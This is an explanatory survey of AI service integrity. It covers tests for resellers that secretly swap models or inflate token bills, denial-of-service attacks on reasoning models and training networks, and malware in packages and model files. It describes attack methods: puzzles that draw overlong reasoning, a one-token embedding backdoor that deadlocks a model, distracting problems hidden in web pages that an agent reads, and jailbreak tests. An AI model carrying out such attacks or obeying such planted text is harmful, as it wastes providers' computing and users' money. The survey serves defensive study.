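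### The audit of shadow APIs

Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to offer well-known models but don't disclose how they get access to them. (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.) These services attract people who can't afford the official service or whose country it doesn't cover. The researchers found 17 of them, used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

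Between September and December 2025, researchers tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, counting each model at each reseller as one of 24 endpoints. The program LLMmap sent every endpoint a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of models it could identify. Eleven endpoints (46%) most closely matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers differed much more from its usual answers than the official service's did.

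In a test on six endpoints whose true models were known, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-positive rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance can't explain the eleven failures observed.

However, some of the eleven do not look like attempts to save money. Two matched a larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and two matched a newer version of Gemini. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small is very unlikely to score so well, so LLMmap had probably picked the nearest model on its list. The match is therefore better evidence that the endpoints differed in some way from the official GPT-5 than that they were running GLM-4-9B.

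The largest fall in accuracy also had no clear link to substitution. The official Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly, while the three resellers' versions averaged 37.0%. On legal questions, the resellers' versions were 40 to 43 percentage points behind. Yet all three passed the LLMmap test for this model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. A shared fault could also explain why the three resellers' results were so similar, since 11 of the 17 services used the same family of open-source relay software.

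The safety tests used jailbreaks and scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. Against one jailbreak, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67, so a researcher using a reseller would have thought the model safer than it was. In another test, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored higher than the official one, but both scores were low, at 0.04 and 0.02.

Across the 24 endpoints, price had no measurable relationship with lost accuracy. One reseller charged 9% above the official price for a model sold as GPT-4o-mini that matched Qwen2.5-7B.

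### Testing many answers together

Statistical tests look for small differences that add up over many requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents one such test. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents another, designed for providers that substitute only some answers. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares which tools a model chooses.

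| Test | Requests | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based test | 100 | 39–64% for 4-bit copies, 5–13% for 8-bit copies | set at 5%, but 8 of 15 with hidden instructions |
| API-TAIL | 200 | at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases, with a tenth of answers substituted | at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints |
| AgentProv | 1,000 | all 630 pairs of different models | none of 36, but 1 of 15 with hidden instructions |

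The detection rates aren't directly comparable, because the rank-based test's rates are averages over every share of substituted answers, from none to all, while AgentProv's are for providers that substituted every answer.

The rank-based test needs a local copy of the claimed model. For each of 100 questions, the auditor gets one answer from the provider and 100 from the local copy. The local copy then scores every answer by how far down its list of likely next tokens the answer's tokens appear. If the provider's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.73. If the provider is serving the claimed model, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor raises an alarm if they are so uneven that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

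Compressing a model to 8 bits changes its answers so little that the test flagged two of the three such models about as often as it wrongly flags honestly served ones. But when Zhu and colleagues tested live services, two commercial providers' versions of a Llama model differed from the local copy in 96% and 99% of repeated tests, compared with 9% for a local copy on another type of graphics card. The test can't show whether such a difference comes from compression, another model or an undisclosed setting.

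### How honest settings mislead the tests

Providers can change a model's output without changing the model. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and decide whether to exclude unlikely tokens, discourage repetition or add hidden instructions before the customer's question.

API-TAIL tries to allow for such differences. It also needs a local copy of the model, which it uses to measure how surprising each token in an answer is. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. The score for the whole answer is:

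z = sum of (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(sum of the variances of surprisal)

An ordinary answer scores near zero. A higher temperature makes all of a provider's answers more surprising, so API-TAIL first finds the temperature at which the batch's scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If a different model wrote only some of the answers, those should still stand out.

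The alarm threshold comes from running the real model under 16 to 19 different settings and allowing for the worst of them. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, this meant raising an alarm at eight unusual answers in 200. If a provider substitutes a tenth of its answers, about 20 of the 200 come from the other model, so a large share of those have to look unusual to trigger the alarm.

How often API-TAIL detects a substitution depends on the substitute model. When a tenth of the short answers were substituted, it always caught DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but caught the previous version of Qwen, run by an outside provider, only 33% of the time. Doubling the number of requests raised this to 62%. When Qwen's own developer ran the previous version and the answers were longer, the test almost never caught it, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. The previous version may be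 the most tempting substitute for a provider, because customers are also less likely to notice it.

The older tests became much weaker when they were calibrated to allow for the settings that honest providers use. The rank-based test, which Mei and colleagues calibrated this way, never detected a 10% substitution in their main comparison. But leaving out some of those settings can cause false alarms. Without the repetition penalties, API-TAIL wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits. Even the full version raised an alarm in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer audits of a provider that openly added its own instructions. Mei and colleagues left this provider out of the 26 they used to measure false alarms.

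Hidden instructions are common. For 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, Wang and colleagues compared the number of tokens reported for a question with their own count. In 44% of cases, the reported count didn't match the model's official format, and some of these endpoints were adding instructions. In a separate experiment, they ran five models with three kinds of added instruction, the shortest being a single space. The rank-based test wrongly reported a different model in 8 of the 15 cases. Model Equality Testing, an older method that compares text character by character, did so in 10.

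### Comparing choices of tools

AgentProv tests a model's preferences between tools, which tend to be stable and which hidden instructions are less likely to change. The auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and asks it to send a message without saying which to use. After 50 requests in each of 20 situations like this, the auditor adds up the squared differences between the provider's choices and those of a trusted copy. It then shuffles the two sets of results together 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

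Unlike the other two tests, AgentProv doesn't require the model's weights. An auditor can use the developer's official service as the trusted copy, so they can check resellers of closed models. The 1,000 requests typically cost less than a dollar in total.

AgentProv's main weakness is that it can miss a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests. If the real model answers half the requests, the differences in the provider's choices are half as large, and their squares only a quarter as large. AgentProv stopped detecting GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o once the real model answered 50% of requests. For GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, it stopped at 40%. AgentProv would therefore be a poor way to catch the 10% substitutions that API-TAIL was designed to detect.

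A provider could also train the cheap model to copy the real one's preferences. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the imitation passed on the 48 situations used in training but failed on 12 new ones. An auditor should therefore keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

If the provider cooperates, the auditor can add a secret mark to the model's output. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the reasoning summary and leaves the answer unchanged. A small adapter makes each model favour a different secret set of words in its summaries, and an auditor who knows the sets counts how often those words appear. The check covers only the summary, so a provider could use the right model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer.

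### Bills that customers can't check

None of these tests can detect a false count of hidden reasoning tokens, because a false count doesn't change the answer. *CoIn* (2025) proposed that providers commit to their hidden reasoning by publishing hashes of it. An auditor then checks that a few blocks of the reasoning are relevant to the answer. This method caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts in the paper's own tests.

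In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) beat this system by repeating the real reasoning, since a copy is as relevant as the original. This added 1,469% to the token count on average, which would turn a $100 charge for reasoning into $1,569. If the system rejected identical blocks, the provider could add a few different tokens to each copy and still inflate the count by 687%.

A second system, PALACE, estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and answer. But the provider writes the answer, and rewording it in a longer style raised the estimate by 30%. Even customers who see the full reasoning can't be sure how many tokens they should pay for, because the same text can be divided in different ways. The word "unhappy", for example, might be one token or two. Hoque and colleagues used this to overcharge by 51%, and a third system, which looks for statistical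 irregularities in the reported counts, didn't detect it. All three systems rely on evidence that the provider supplies or can influence.

These experiments show how a dishonest provider could cheat, but there is much less evidence about providers' actual behaviour. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) found that most of the resellers it examined charged about the expected amount for GPT-4o, but two had billing gaps of 7.6% and 62.8%.

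A provider can also report an honest token count but secretly make the model write more. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this, the simplest being a hidden instruction to explain things at greater length. Every method made answers more than ten times longer on average, and one made them 720 times longer. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, so the normal answers in that case must have averaged fewer than six tokens. The increase would probably be much smaller for a customer who already wanted a long report. With the hidden instruction, average accuracy rose from 77.9% to 79.8%, so customers would have little reason to complain about quality.

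To detect whether a provider is stretching its answers, the auditor asks 20 questions twice, once normally and once with a request for a longer answer. If an answer grows from 50 tokens to 150, the provider probably wasn't already stretching it. If it grows only from 600 to 620, the model may have had little room to add more. This method detected 85.1% of inflated services on average, with a false alarm rate below 2%. It flagged seven of 15 real services. Some of the seven may have had standing instructions to be thorough, which Chen and colleagues also count as inflation if the provider doesn't disclose them.

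### Proving a random sample of requests

A provider could instead prove that it ran the right model. Proving every answer would be very expensive, but a small random sample is enough to catch a provider that cheats often. Suppose it cheats on 10% of requests. One random check has a 90% chance of missing the cheating, and 30 checks miss it with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. They therefore catch at least one dishonest answer with probability:

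1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

The result is the same whether the provider answers a million requests or a billion. It assumes that each check is conclusive and that the provider can't tell which requests will be checked. If the provider recognises 24 of the 30 checked requests and answers those honestly, the remaining six have only a 47% chance of catching it. If a provider cheats on just 1% of requests, 30 checks have only a 26% chance of catching it.

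*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) builds a system around this idea. The provider first publishes a hash of its model. With each answer, it sends a hash of the scores the model used to choose its tokens. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer, when it is too late to change those scores. The provider must then rerun the request with a high-precision version of the model it committed to and prove how far the two sets of scores differ. The proof also covers the number of tokens, so the provider can't overstate it.

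Rounding makes honest runs differ slightly too. IMMACULATE measures the difference at each token by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. If one run gives two tokens chances of 70% and 30% and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, honest runs exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens, compared with 1.7% for an 8-bit copy and 11% for a substitute with 8 billion parameters.

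A single answer contains too few tokens to separate these cases reliably. Guo and colleagues set a threshold to keep false alarms below one in 100,000, a rate they estimated because they tested only a few thousand requests. At this threshold, a check detected a smaller model 42% to 99% of the time, but an 8-bit copy only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time.

The checks are therefore far from conclusive, and the auditor needs more of them. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and each check has a 42% chance of recognising a dishonest answer, a random check succeeds 4.2% of the time. The auditor then needs about 70 checks for a 95% chance of catching the provider. If each check recognises only 1% of dishonest answers, it needs about 3,000:

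1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.01)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Guo and colleagues propose running 3,000 checks a day and accusing a provider only after four alarms, to protect honest providers. This lowers the chance of catching the same cheat to about 35% a day, but the chance of catching it within ten days is about 99%.

Keeping the necessary records slowed the service by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, so 3,000 proofs take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary requests. That is a small burden for a company that answers billions of requests a day. A small provider that answers 100,000 a day would need at least 12 times as long to produce the proofs as to answer a day's requests. It could manage ten proofs a day, but at that rate 3,000 would take ten months.

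IMMACULATE also can't show that the committed model is the one customers were promised. Anyone can verify this for an open model by calculating its hash and comparing it with the commitment, but the developer of a closed model could commit to a cheaper version from the start and pass every check.

### Secure hardware and full cryptographic proofs

Some processors have a secure area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. This area can sign a statement of which program it ran, and a customer can check the signature. Guo and colleagues describe IMMACULATE as working without trusted hardware, but their prototype produced its proofs inside such an area on an ordinary processor. IMMACULATE still doesn't need secure graphics processors, which are less widely available.

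| Method | Extra cost | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure graphics processors | about 20% on every request | the chip maker |
| IMMACULATE, as tested | 1% or less on every request, plus 400–900 times the usual running time for each one checked | the chip maker, and an auditor whom the provider can't recognise |
| Full cryptographic proofs | too high for large commercial services | the designers of the proof system and its software |

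Secure graphics processors are the most practical of these options for a data centre that already owns them. The 20% figure is for Nvidia's H100, and many other AI chips lack the feature. The feature is harder to rely on in a decentralised network, where a dishonest provider may keep the machine at home and have plenty of time to tamper with it. Anyone who extracted the signing key could produce valid statements for work the machine never did.

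Full cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the chip maker, and zero-knowledge versions also keep the model secret. But existing systems require the model to use whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern graphics processors. For open models, having someone else repeat part of the work, as TOPLOC does, takes much less computation. A company that keeps its model secret can use this method only if it trusts the checker with a copy.

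## Denial of service against reasoning models and training networks

Customers can also harm an honest provider, either by flooding its service with requests or by sending a few that each take a lot of computation. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, note that the second kind of attack often gets past the filters that stop floods, because the requests are few and each looks normal. The idea goes back to research published in 2021, in which inputs called "sponge examples" raised one translation system's response time from a millisecond to six seconds.

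### Why long reasoning is expensive

A language model produces one token at a time, and every token takes another pass through the model. The computation needed for an answer therefore rises at least in proportion to its length. The provider can't know in advance how much computation an answer will need, because the length depends on what the model writes.

Reasoning models are especially exposed to denial of service because they may write thousands of tokens of working before they answer even a question of a few lines. The server also has to keep intermediate results for every token in graphics memory until the answer is finished. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the answer, so one long answer can use as much memory as many short ones.

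Suppose 1% of requests draw 15,000 tokens each and the rest draw 500. In every 100 requests, the expensive one takes this share of all the tokens generated:

15,000 / (15,000 + 99 × 500) = 15,000 / 64,500 ≈ 23%

If a little over 3% of requests used this many tokens, they would account for half the total. If honest users mostly asked hard questions and the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, attack requests making up 1% of the traffic would use only about 3% of the tokens. The attack does the most damage to services that mainly answer easy questions, but those services can also set a strict length limit without affecting many users.

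Flat-rate subscriptions encourage this kind of attack, since the attacker pays the same however long the answers are.

### Attacks that draw overlong answers

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used short, natural-looking puzzles to make models reason at length. The attacker only needs to be able to send questions, as any customer can. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, which newer versions have since replaced. The models wrote an average of 18,759 tokens per answer to the most effective set of puzzles, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions and 11,926 for problems from a school mathematics competition. An attacker could therefore get nearly two thirds as many tokens by copying published problems. The two models that don't reason before answering, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, wrote only 4,148 and 2,688 tokens in response to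 the puzzles.

The attack in *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also requires only a customer's access. It searches for inputs that make a model write for as long as possible. In tests on eight models, it found inputs that produced outputs up to the tests' 4,096-token limit. At the prices listed in the paper, the search cost about two cents for DeepSeek R1 and 44 cents for one of OpenAI's models. The inputs worked best on the model they were made for. Those made for a small DeepSeek model mostly drew fewer than 800 tokens from unrelated models.

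The "deadlock" attack requires much more access. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes an attacker who alters an open model, publishes it and waits for a provider to run it. The attacker changes only the numbers that represent one rare token. When a request contains that token, the model keeps generating objections to its own reasoning and never reaches a conclusion. Like other backdoors, this one barely changes the model's scores on ordinary quality tests.

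Attacks can also make models that don't reason before answering write too much. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on small, older open models. Their strongest attack raised Phi-3's average output from 2,687 to 11,061 tokens. But the tests let Phi-3 write up to 16,384 tokens, four times the length it was designed to handle, and a commercial service would probably have stopped it sooner.

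| Attack | Models tested | Average tokens under attack | Average tokens normally | Access needed | Measured effect on other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb | 10 | 18,759 | 1,158 for easy questions, 11,926 for competition problems | sending questions | throughput halved when 10% of requests were malicious |
| ThinkTrap | 8 | up to the limit of 4,096 | compared only with other attacks | sending questions | a small server ran out of memory |
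| Deadlock | 4 | 4,000, the limit, every time | 525–1,631 | altering a model that the provider then runs | not measured |
| Strongest attack in Manu and colleagues | 4 | 2,055–11,061 | 369–2,687 | sending text | not measured |

### How much other users notice

Liu and colleagues used a server that handled one request at a time to measure the effect on honest users. These users asked simple factual questions, and the researchers replaced 10% of the questions with malicious ones.

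| Maximum tokens per answer | Honest requests per minute without an attack | Honest requests per minute under attack | Attackers' share of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27.4% |
| 8,000 | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43.0% |
| 16,000 | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57.2% |
| 32,000 | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64.3% |

With 1% malicious requests and the highest limit, attackers took 20.7% of the computing time, close to the 23% in the example above. The figures are somewhat noisy, though, because the test used only 100 requests. On a server that handles one request at a time, honest users should lose about the same share of throughput as the attackers take in computing time. At the highest limit, honest users lost 50% while the attackers took 64%, so the remaining honest requests must have been quicker than average.

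Most commercial servers instead generate tokens for many requests together and start a new request whenever one finishes, a method known as continuous batching. A long answer then occupies one place in the batch without holding up the others. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested such a server with 16 places. Even when half to three quarters of the requests were malicious, honest users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and later tokens arrived about 7% more slowly.

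This protection fails when the graphics memory fills up. New requests then wait, and the server may interrupt running requests and later repeat some of their work. In heavier tests, an existing overlong-answer attack raised the average wait for a small DeepSeek reasoning model from 0.08 to 13.3 seconds. Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that adjusts its requests to keep memory nearly full. It raised the average wait for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from 0.13 seconds to more than 100, and each attack cost less than a dollar at typical token prices. The attack cost less during busy periods, because honest users had already filled part of the memory.

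Adding hardware made this attack much less effective, and spreading the model over eight graphics cards stopped it. A large company can therefore withstand attacks that would overwhelm a home provider with a single card.

The server test in *ThinkTrap* shows how easily a small provider can fail. Li and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four older gaming graphics cards and sent it ten malicious requests a minute. The server ran out of memory after about 80 requests, and many requests failed or timed out. But the server was so slow that it still struggled when the researchers limited answers to 256 tokens. Ten such answers a minute require only about 43 tokens a second, so ten ordinary requests a minute might have overloaded it too.

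### Length limits

A hard limit stops every answer after a set number of tokens, so an attacker can't evade it by disguising a request. However, honest users whose questions need more tokens get incomplete answers. Gu and colleagues point out that the extent of this harm depends on where the provider sets the limit, not on the attacker's skill.

No token limit separates attacks from hard questions well. In the earlier example, limiting answers to 12,000 tokens would only reduce the attackers' share from 23% to about 20%. A limit of 4,000 would reduce it to 7% but cut off many answers to hard questions. DeepSeek R1 used an average of 18,136 tokens on the competition problems, so even a limit of 16,000 would cut off many of its answers.

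The provider could set a higher limit for questions that look harder. This is fairer to honest users, but an attacker's puzzle also looks hard and would get the higher limit.

Asking the model to be brief is much less reliable. Gu and colleagues report that one such instruction shortened answers by about 48% with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. However, a request can contain text that overrides the instruction. In the deadlock tests, three methods meant to shorten or skip the reasoning failed every time.

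A limit on each answer also doesn't limit the total computation used by a task that needs many answers. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) in which misleading tool descriptions led to chains of calls totalling more than 60,000 tokens. The provider would also need a limit for the whole task, which could stop legitimate tasks before they finish.

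### Token budgets and prices

A token budget limits how many tokens each customer can use over a longer period, so an occasional hard question can still get a full answer. With a daily budget of 100,000 tokens, a customer could ask about 86 questions like the simple factual ones in *ReasoningBomb*, but only eight like the competition problems. Researchers and programmers would reach the limit long before someone who uses the model to look up facts.

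Attackers can get around individual budgets by opening more accounts. The provider can set an overall limit for customers it doesn't know, but honest newcomers then compete with the attacker for the same allowance. Checking identities or payment details makes extra accounts harder to get but takes away some privacy, which is a particular problem for networks that promise anonymous access.

Charging by the token makes attackers pay for the computation they use, while still letting honest customers buy long answers. At $10 per million tokens, the average ReasoningBomb answer costs about 19 cents. That would discourage someone who wants to waste a provider's money for the price of a subscription, but it would do little to discourage a competitor who gains from an outage, especially when a small server can fail after 80 requests. Free trials weaken the deterrent further. Charging by the token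 also rewards dishonest providers for making answers longer.

Budgets and prices don't help when an attacker uses somebody else's account. Gu and colleagues describe OverThink, an attack that hides distracting problems in public web pages. When an honest user's model reads such a page, it works on those problems as well as the user's question. The attack increased the amount of reasoning by up to 46 times, and the user would pay for the extra reasoning or lose part of their daily budget.

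Providers can also share computing time more fairly. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that gives each request a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, before sending it to the back of the queue. This kept a 70-billion-parameter model running under an attack that otherwise brought the service down. But a legitimate request that needs 10,000 tokens would have to wait in the queue ten times, and an attacker with many accounts could still lengthen the queue. The scheduler is probably a better first defence than a low length limit, because it delays long answers without cutting them off.

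### Detecting and caching attack prompts

Detection works well against clumsy attacks. Liu and colleagues combined a filter for unnatural text with a language model used to check whether a request was designed to cause excessive reasoning. The combination caught every request from two older attacks, but only 0.2% of the ReasoningBomb puzzles.

The researchers then added a language model that examined the first 2,000 tokens of each answer. The combined system caught 1.6% of the attacks and flagged 1.1% of the honest competition problems. Making it stricter would probably block many more people with hard questions, because those questions look so much like the attacks. General safety measures are unlikely to help much either. *SHIELD* (2026), which proposes a defence against resource exhaustion, notes that they offer limited protection because they don't target this behaviour.

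Providers can also check for repetition while the model writes. In the ThinkTrap tests, a detector for repeated four-token sequences delayed the collapse by only a few dozen requests. The overlong answers repeated ideas more than exact words. The detector also slowed the service for everyone, because it had to inspect every answer.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a provider could cache the results of reading a known attack prompt and reuse them when the same prompt arrives again. This would save very little computation, because their shortest puzzles averaged 60 tokens and led to about 17,000 tokens of output. The prompt is less than half a percent of the total.

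Storing whole answers would save much more, but only for prompts that the provider had already seen. The researchers trained their attack to vary its puzzles, which makes exact matches less likely. If the provider also matched similar prompts, an honest user with a slightly different problem could receive the wrong answer. Users who repeat a question because the first answer was bad would get the same answer again.

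### Flooded coordinators in training networks

None of these measurements comes from a training network such as Bittensor's, or from Petals or Hivemind, two open-source projects that let people run or train models together over the internet. Raj and colleagues name denial of service among the threats that significantly affect federated learning, but there is little evidence on deliberate attacks, so estimates of the damage have to rely mostly on how the systems work and on accidental failures.

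The coordinator is the most obvious target. Pluralis-8B's admission server received around 100,000 requests to join on a typical day. That is about one a second, which a modest server could handle, so the run provides little evidence about how the system would perform under a flooding attack. If the admission server failed, machines already in the run could continue for a while, but new ones could not join to replace those that left.

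Flooding the directory that workers use to find each other could stop training sooner. The central Metadata Store in Pluralis' newer design has rate limits and signature checks, but an attacker could open many accounts or send large numbers of invalid signatures for it to check.

Attackers can also overload validators, because sending a copied update takes far less computation than testing it. The earlier version of Gauntlet limited this work by testing only five peers per round, but each peer is then tested less often as attackers add identities. If the number of active peers rose from 25 to 250, each would be tested about once every 50 rounds instead of once every five. Adding many identities could therefore give a poisoner more time between tests, even if the validator never slowed down.

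### Late updates and sudden departures

Suppose 20 clients normally finish a training round in ten minutes. If the server waits for all of them, a client that withholds its update until 30 minutes into the round makes the round three times as long, and a client that never sends its update halts training for everyone.

A deadline of 12 minutes prevents this, but an attacker can still submit just before the deadline every time and make each round 20% longer. A stricter deadline would reduce the delay an attacker can cause but exclude more honest clients with slow connections. Some lateness is inevitable in a large group. If each of the 20 clients is late 1% of the time, 18% of rounds will have at least one late update.

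Gauntlet reduces the problem by using a deadline and spare peers. A server can also accept late updates in a later round. This wastes less work, but those updates were calculated from an out-of-date model.

Pipeline parallelism is more sensitive to departures because the slowest stage sets the pace for the whole run. If the contributors' machines had all left one middle stage of Pluralis-8B together, the run would have lost only about one in nine of its machines, but that stage would have slowed to about 36% of its normal speed and the rest of the pipeline would have had to wait for it.

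An attacker would find this difficult to arrange, because the admission server chose each machine's stage. New arrivals could also fill the gap. The large departure near step 40,000 suggests that the system could recover from a serious loss of machines. It doesn't show what would happen if an attacker's machines kept joining and leaving, each taking up a place and requiring a download before it contributed anything.

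A stage with only one worker has no such protection. If that worker leaves, the run stops, and the operator loses any training in that stage since the last saved copy. Keeping several copies of every stage avoids this but requires more machines.

### When lost availability becomes lost integrity

A length limit keeps a service available by cutting some answers short. If the model hasn't reached a conclusion by then, the user may get an incomplete answer or one based on unfinished reasoning. The service then appears to work normally but gives worse answers to the hardest questions.

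Gu and colleagues measured the effects of an attack on an image recognition system. A small model on the user's device handled easy pictures and sent uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. The attack made more pictures look uncertain, which overloaded the cloud model. Limiting the total number of pictures from unknown users reduced the slowest response times from about 1.7 seconds to 0.085 seconds. But the cloud service then rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from these users, up from 2.8%. The small model handled the rejected pictures instead, and the estimated accuracy for honest users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

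Excluding honest clients can do more damage in training, because robust aggregation usually depends on an honest majority. Suppose ten honest clients propose a change of +1 to a parameter and four attackers propose −1. The median is +1, so the attackers fail. If they flood the connections of seven honest clients so that those clients miss the deadline, only three honest updates remain against the attackers' four. The median becomes −1 without the attackers opening any extra accounts.

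The server could refuse to update the model unless at least ten of the 14 clients respond. Blocking seven clients would then stop the round instead of giving the attackers control of the median. But the attackers could still stop every round by blocking five honest clients, or by blocking one and withholding their own four updates.

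## Malware in packages, model files and model servers

Flooding a participant's connection can keep its updates out of the model, but an attacker who takes over the participant's computer can also steal money, passwords and computing power, or send updates in the participant's name. Malware can arrive in the software package that people install to join a network, in a model file they download, or through a flaw in the program they use to serve a model.

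### The Bittensor theft of 2024

Bittensor, the network that later paid the contributors to Covenant-72B, distributes its software through PyPI, a public site for Python packages. On 22 May 2024, someone used leaked credentials to upload a fake version 6.12.2 before the Opentensor Foundation released the real one later that day.

According to *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) by Manifold, a company that builds on Bittensor, the attacker changed only the file that handled users' wallets. Each wallet has two kinds of secret key: a coldkey, which controls the owner's money, and a hotkey, which identifies their miner or validator to the network. Whenever a program read either key, the altered code sent a copy to an address ending in opentensor.io, which resembled Opentensor's real site, opentensor.ai. The code then returned the key as usual and ignored any errors in sending the copy, so the software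 seemed to work normally.

Opentensor's own upload failed that evening because PyPI already had a version 6.12.2, but nobody noticed. Manifold suggests that a slow blockchain upgrade at the same time may have hidden the error message.

The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives Opentensor's timeline for the main theft. The attacker began emptying wallets at 19:06 UTC on 2 July. Opentensor noticed the unusual transfers at 19:26 and halted all transactions at 19:41, 35 minutes after the theft began. By then the attacker had taken about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million.

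The attacker tried to move some of this through a bridge, a service that converts TAO into a token on the Ethereum blockchain. The bridge's operators shut it down at 19:31, ten minutes before the whole network stopped. About 3,000 TAO had already crossed, and another 10,000 got stuck when the attacker sent it into the closed bridge. Manifold, which helped shut the bridge down, attributes the quick response mostly to luck.

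The total loss may have been about twice as large. JustM2J, a company that took over the claims of most victims, is suing two former Opentensor employees and a job applicant whom Opentensor rejected. Its allegations appear in *JustM2J LLC v. Brewer* (2025), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. They include thefts of 1,031 TAO on 30 May and 28,368 TAO on 1 June, which would bring the total to 61,794 TAO from 32 wallets.

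JustM2J values this at $30.3 million, or about $490 per token, which is roughly twice the price on 2 July. Rekt's *Bittensor* values the 1 June theft at $11.2 million at the time, so the three thefts together were probably worth about $20 million when they happened.

In November 2025 the court allowed the wiretapping claims to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alleged $30 Million Bittensor Thieves Must Face Wiretap Claims* (2025). The ruling doesn't establish who carried out the attack, because a judge at this stage assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

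One wallet lost nearly as much on 1 June as 30 wallets lost on 2 July. If the earlier thefts used the same stolen keys, the false package had led to the 1 June loss a month before Opentensor discovered it.

### Shared software and central control

Thousands of people can own the machines in a network and still depend on whoever holds the password to one software package. The attacker obtained Bittensor users' keys through their wallet software, without having to break the network's cryptography or outvote its validators. Opentensor correctly said that the blockchain itself was unaffected, but this was little help to users whose keys had leaked.

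Operators can also spread a bad package by requiring participants to install it. JustM2J alleges that FileTAO, a subnet run by the accused, published an update that forced its participants to install the false version. Whether or not this is true, participants in any such network usually have to run the version the operator specifies or lose their place and pay.

Installing updates promptly, normally good advice, would have made users more likely to lose money. Opentensor said the people at risk had downloaded the package between 22 and 29 May, so waiting a week to update might have protected them. JustM2J says the false version was available until 2 July, in which case waiting a week wouldn't have helped. Comparing the package with the real source code, which Opentensor had published on the code-sharing site GitHub, would have protected users better.

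The attackers who published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI in 2026 also left the project's source code untouched, according to SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026). LiteLLM connects applications to more than 100 model providers, and the malicious versions stole credentials. In both cases, someone who inspected only the public source code would have found nothing wrong.

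Attackers can also publish malicious packages under their own accounts, which better protection for Opentensor's password can't stop. GitLab (2025) found PyPI packages that had names very similar to Bittensor's and stole users' funds when they tried to stake them. *MAL-2026-5330* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a package aimed at Bittensor subnet operators. It copied whatever was on the user's clipboard, which could include the recovery phrase for their wallet. A poisoned coding model could also steer people towards a malicious package, as the outside-library attack in *Hail to the Thief* showed.

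Opentensor halted the network by putting the validators behind a firewall, so that no other machine could connect to the blockchain. This protected money the attacker hadn't yet moved, but also stopped honest users from moving theirs. Transactions were still suspended about a day and a half later.

If nobody had been able to halt the network, the attacker could have kept emptying wallets for as long as the keys worked. But anyone who can halt a network to stop a thief can also halt it for other reasons, and so can someone who steals their credentials. In 2024 Bittensor's AI work was decentralised, but control over publishing its software and stopping its blockchain was much less so. Requiring two or three people to approve each release would have made a single leaked password much less dangerous, while still letting everyone use the same package.

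### How a model file can run code

The file that stores a model's parameters may contain instructions as well as numbers. Many models are saved in pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding the saved object. For example, the steps for restoring a table of parameters may name a function that builds the table and have Python call it with the stored numbers.

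A file in this format can also call other functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. Python runs them while it loads the file, before the user has asked the model a question. The file can install malware and then load a model that works normally, so testing the model's answers won't reveal the attack.

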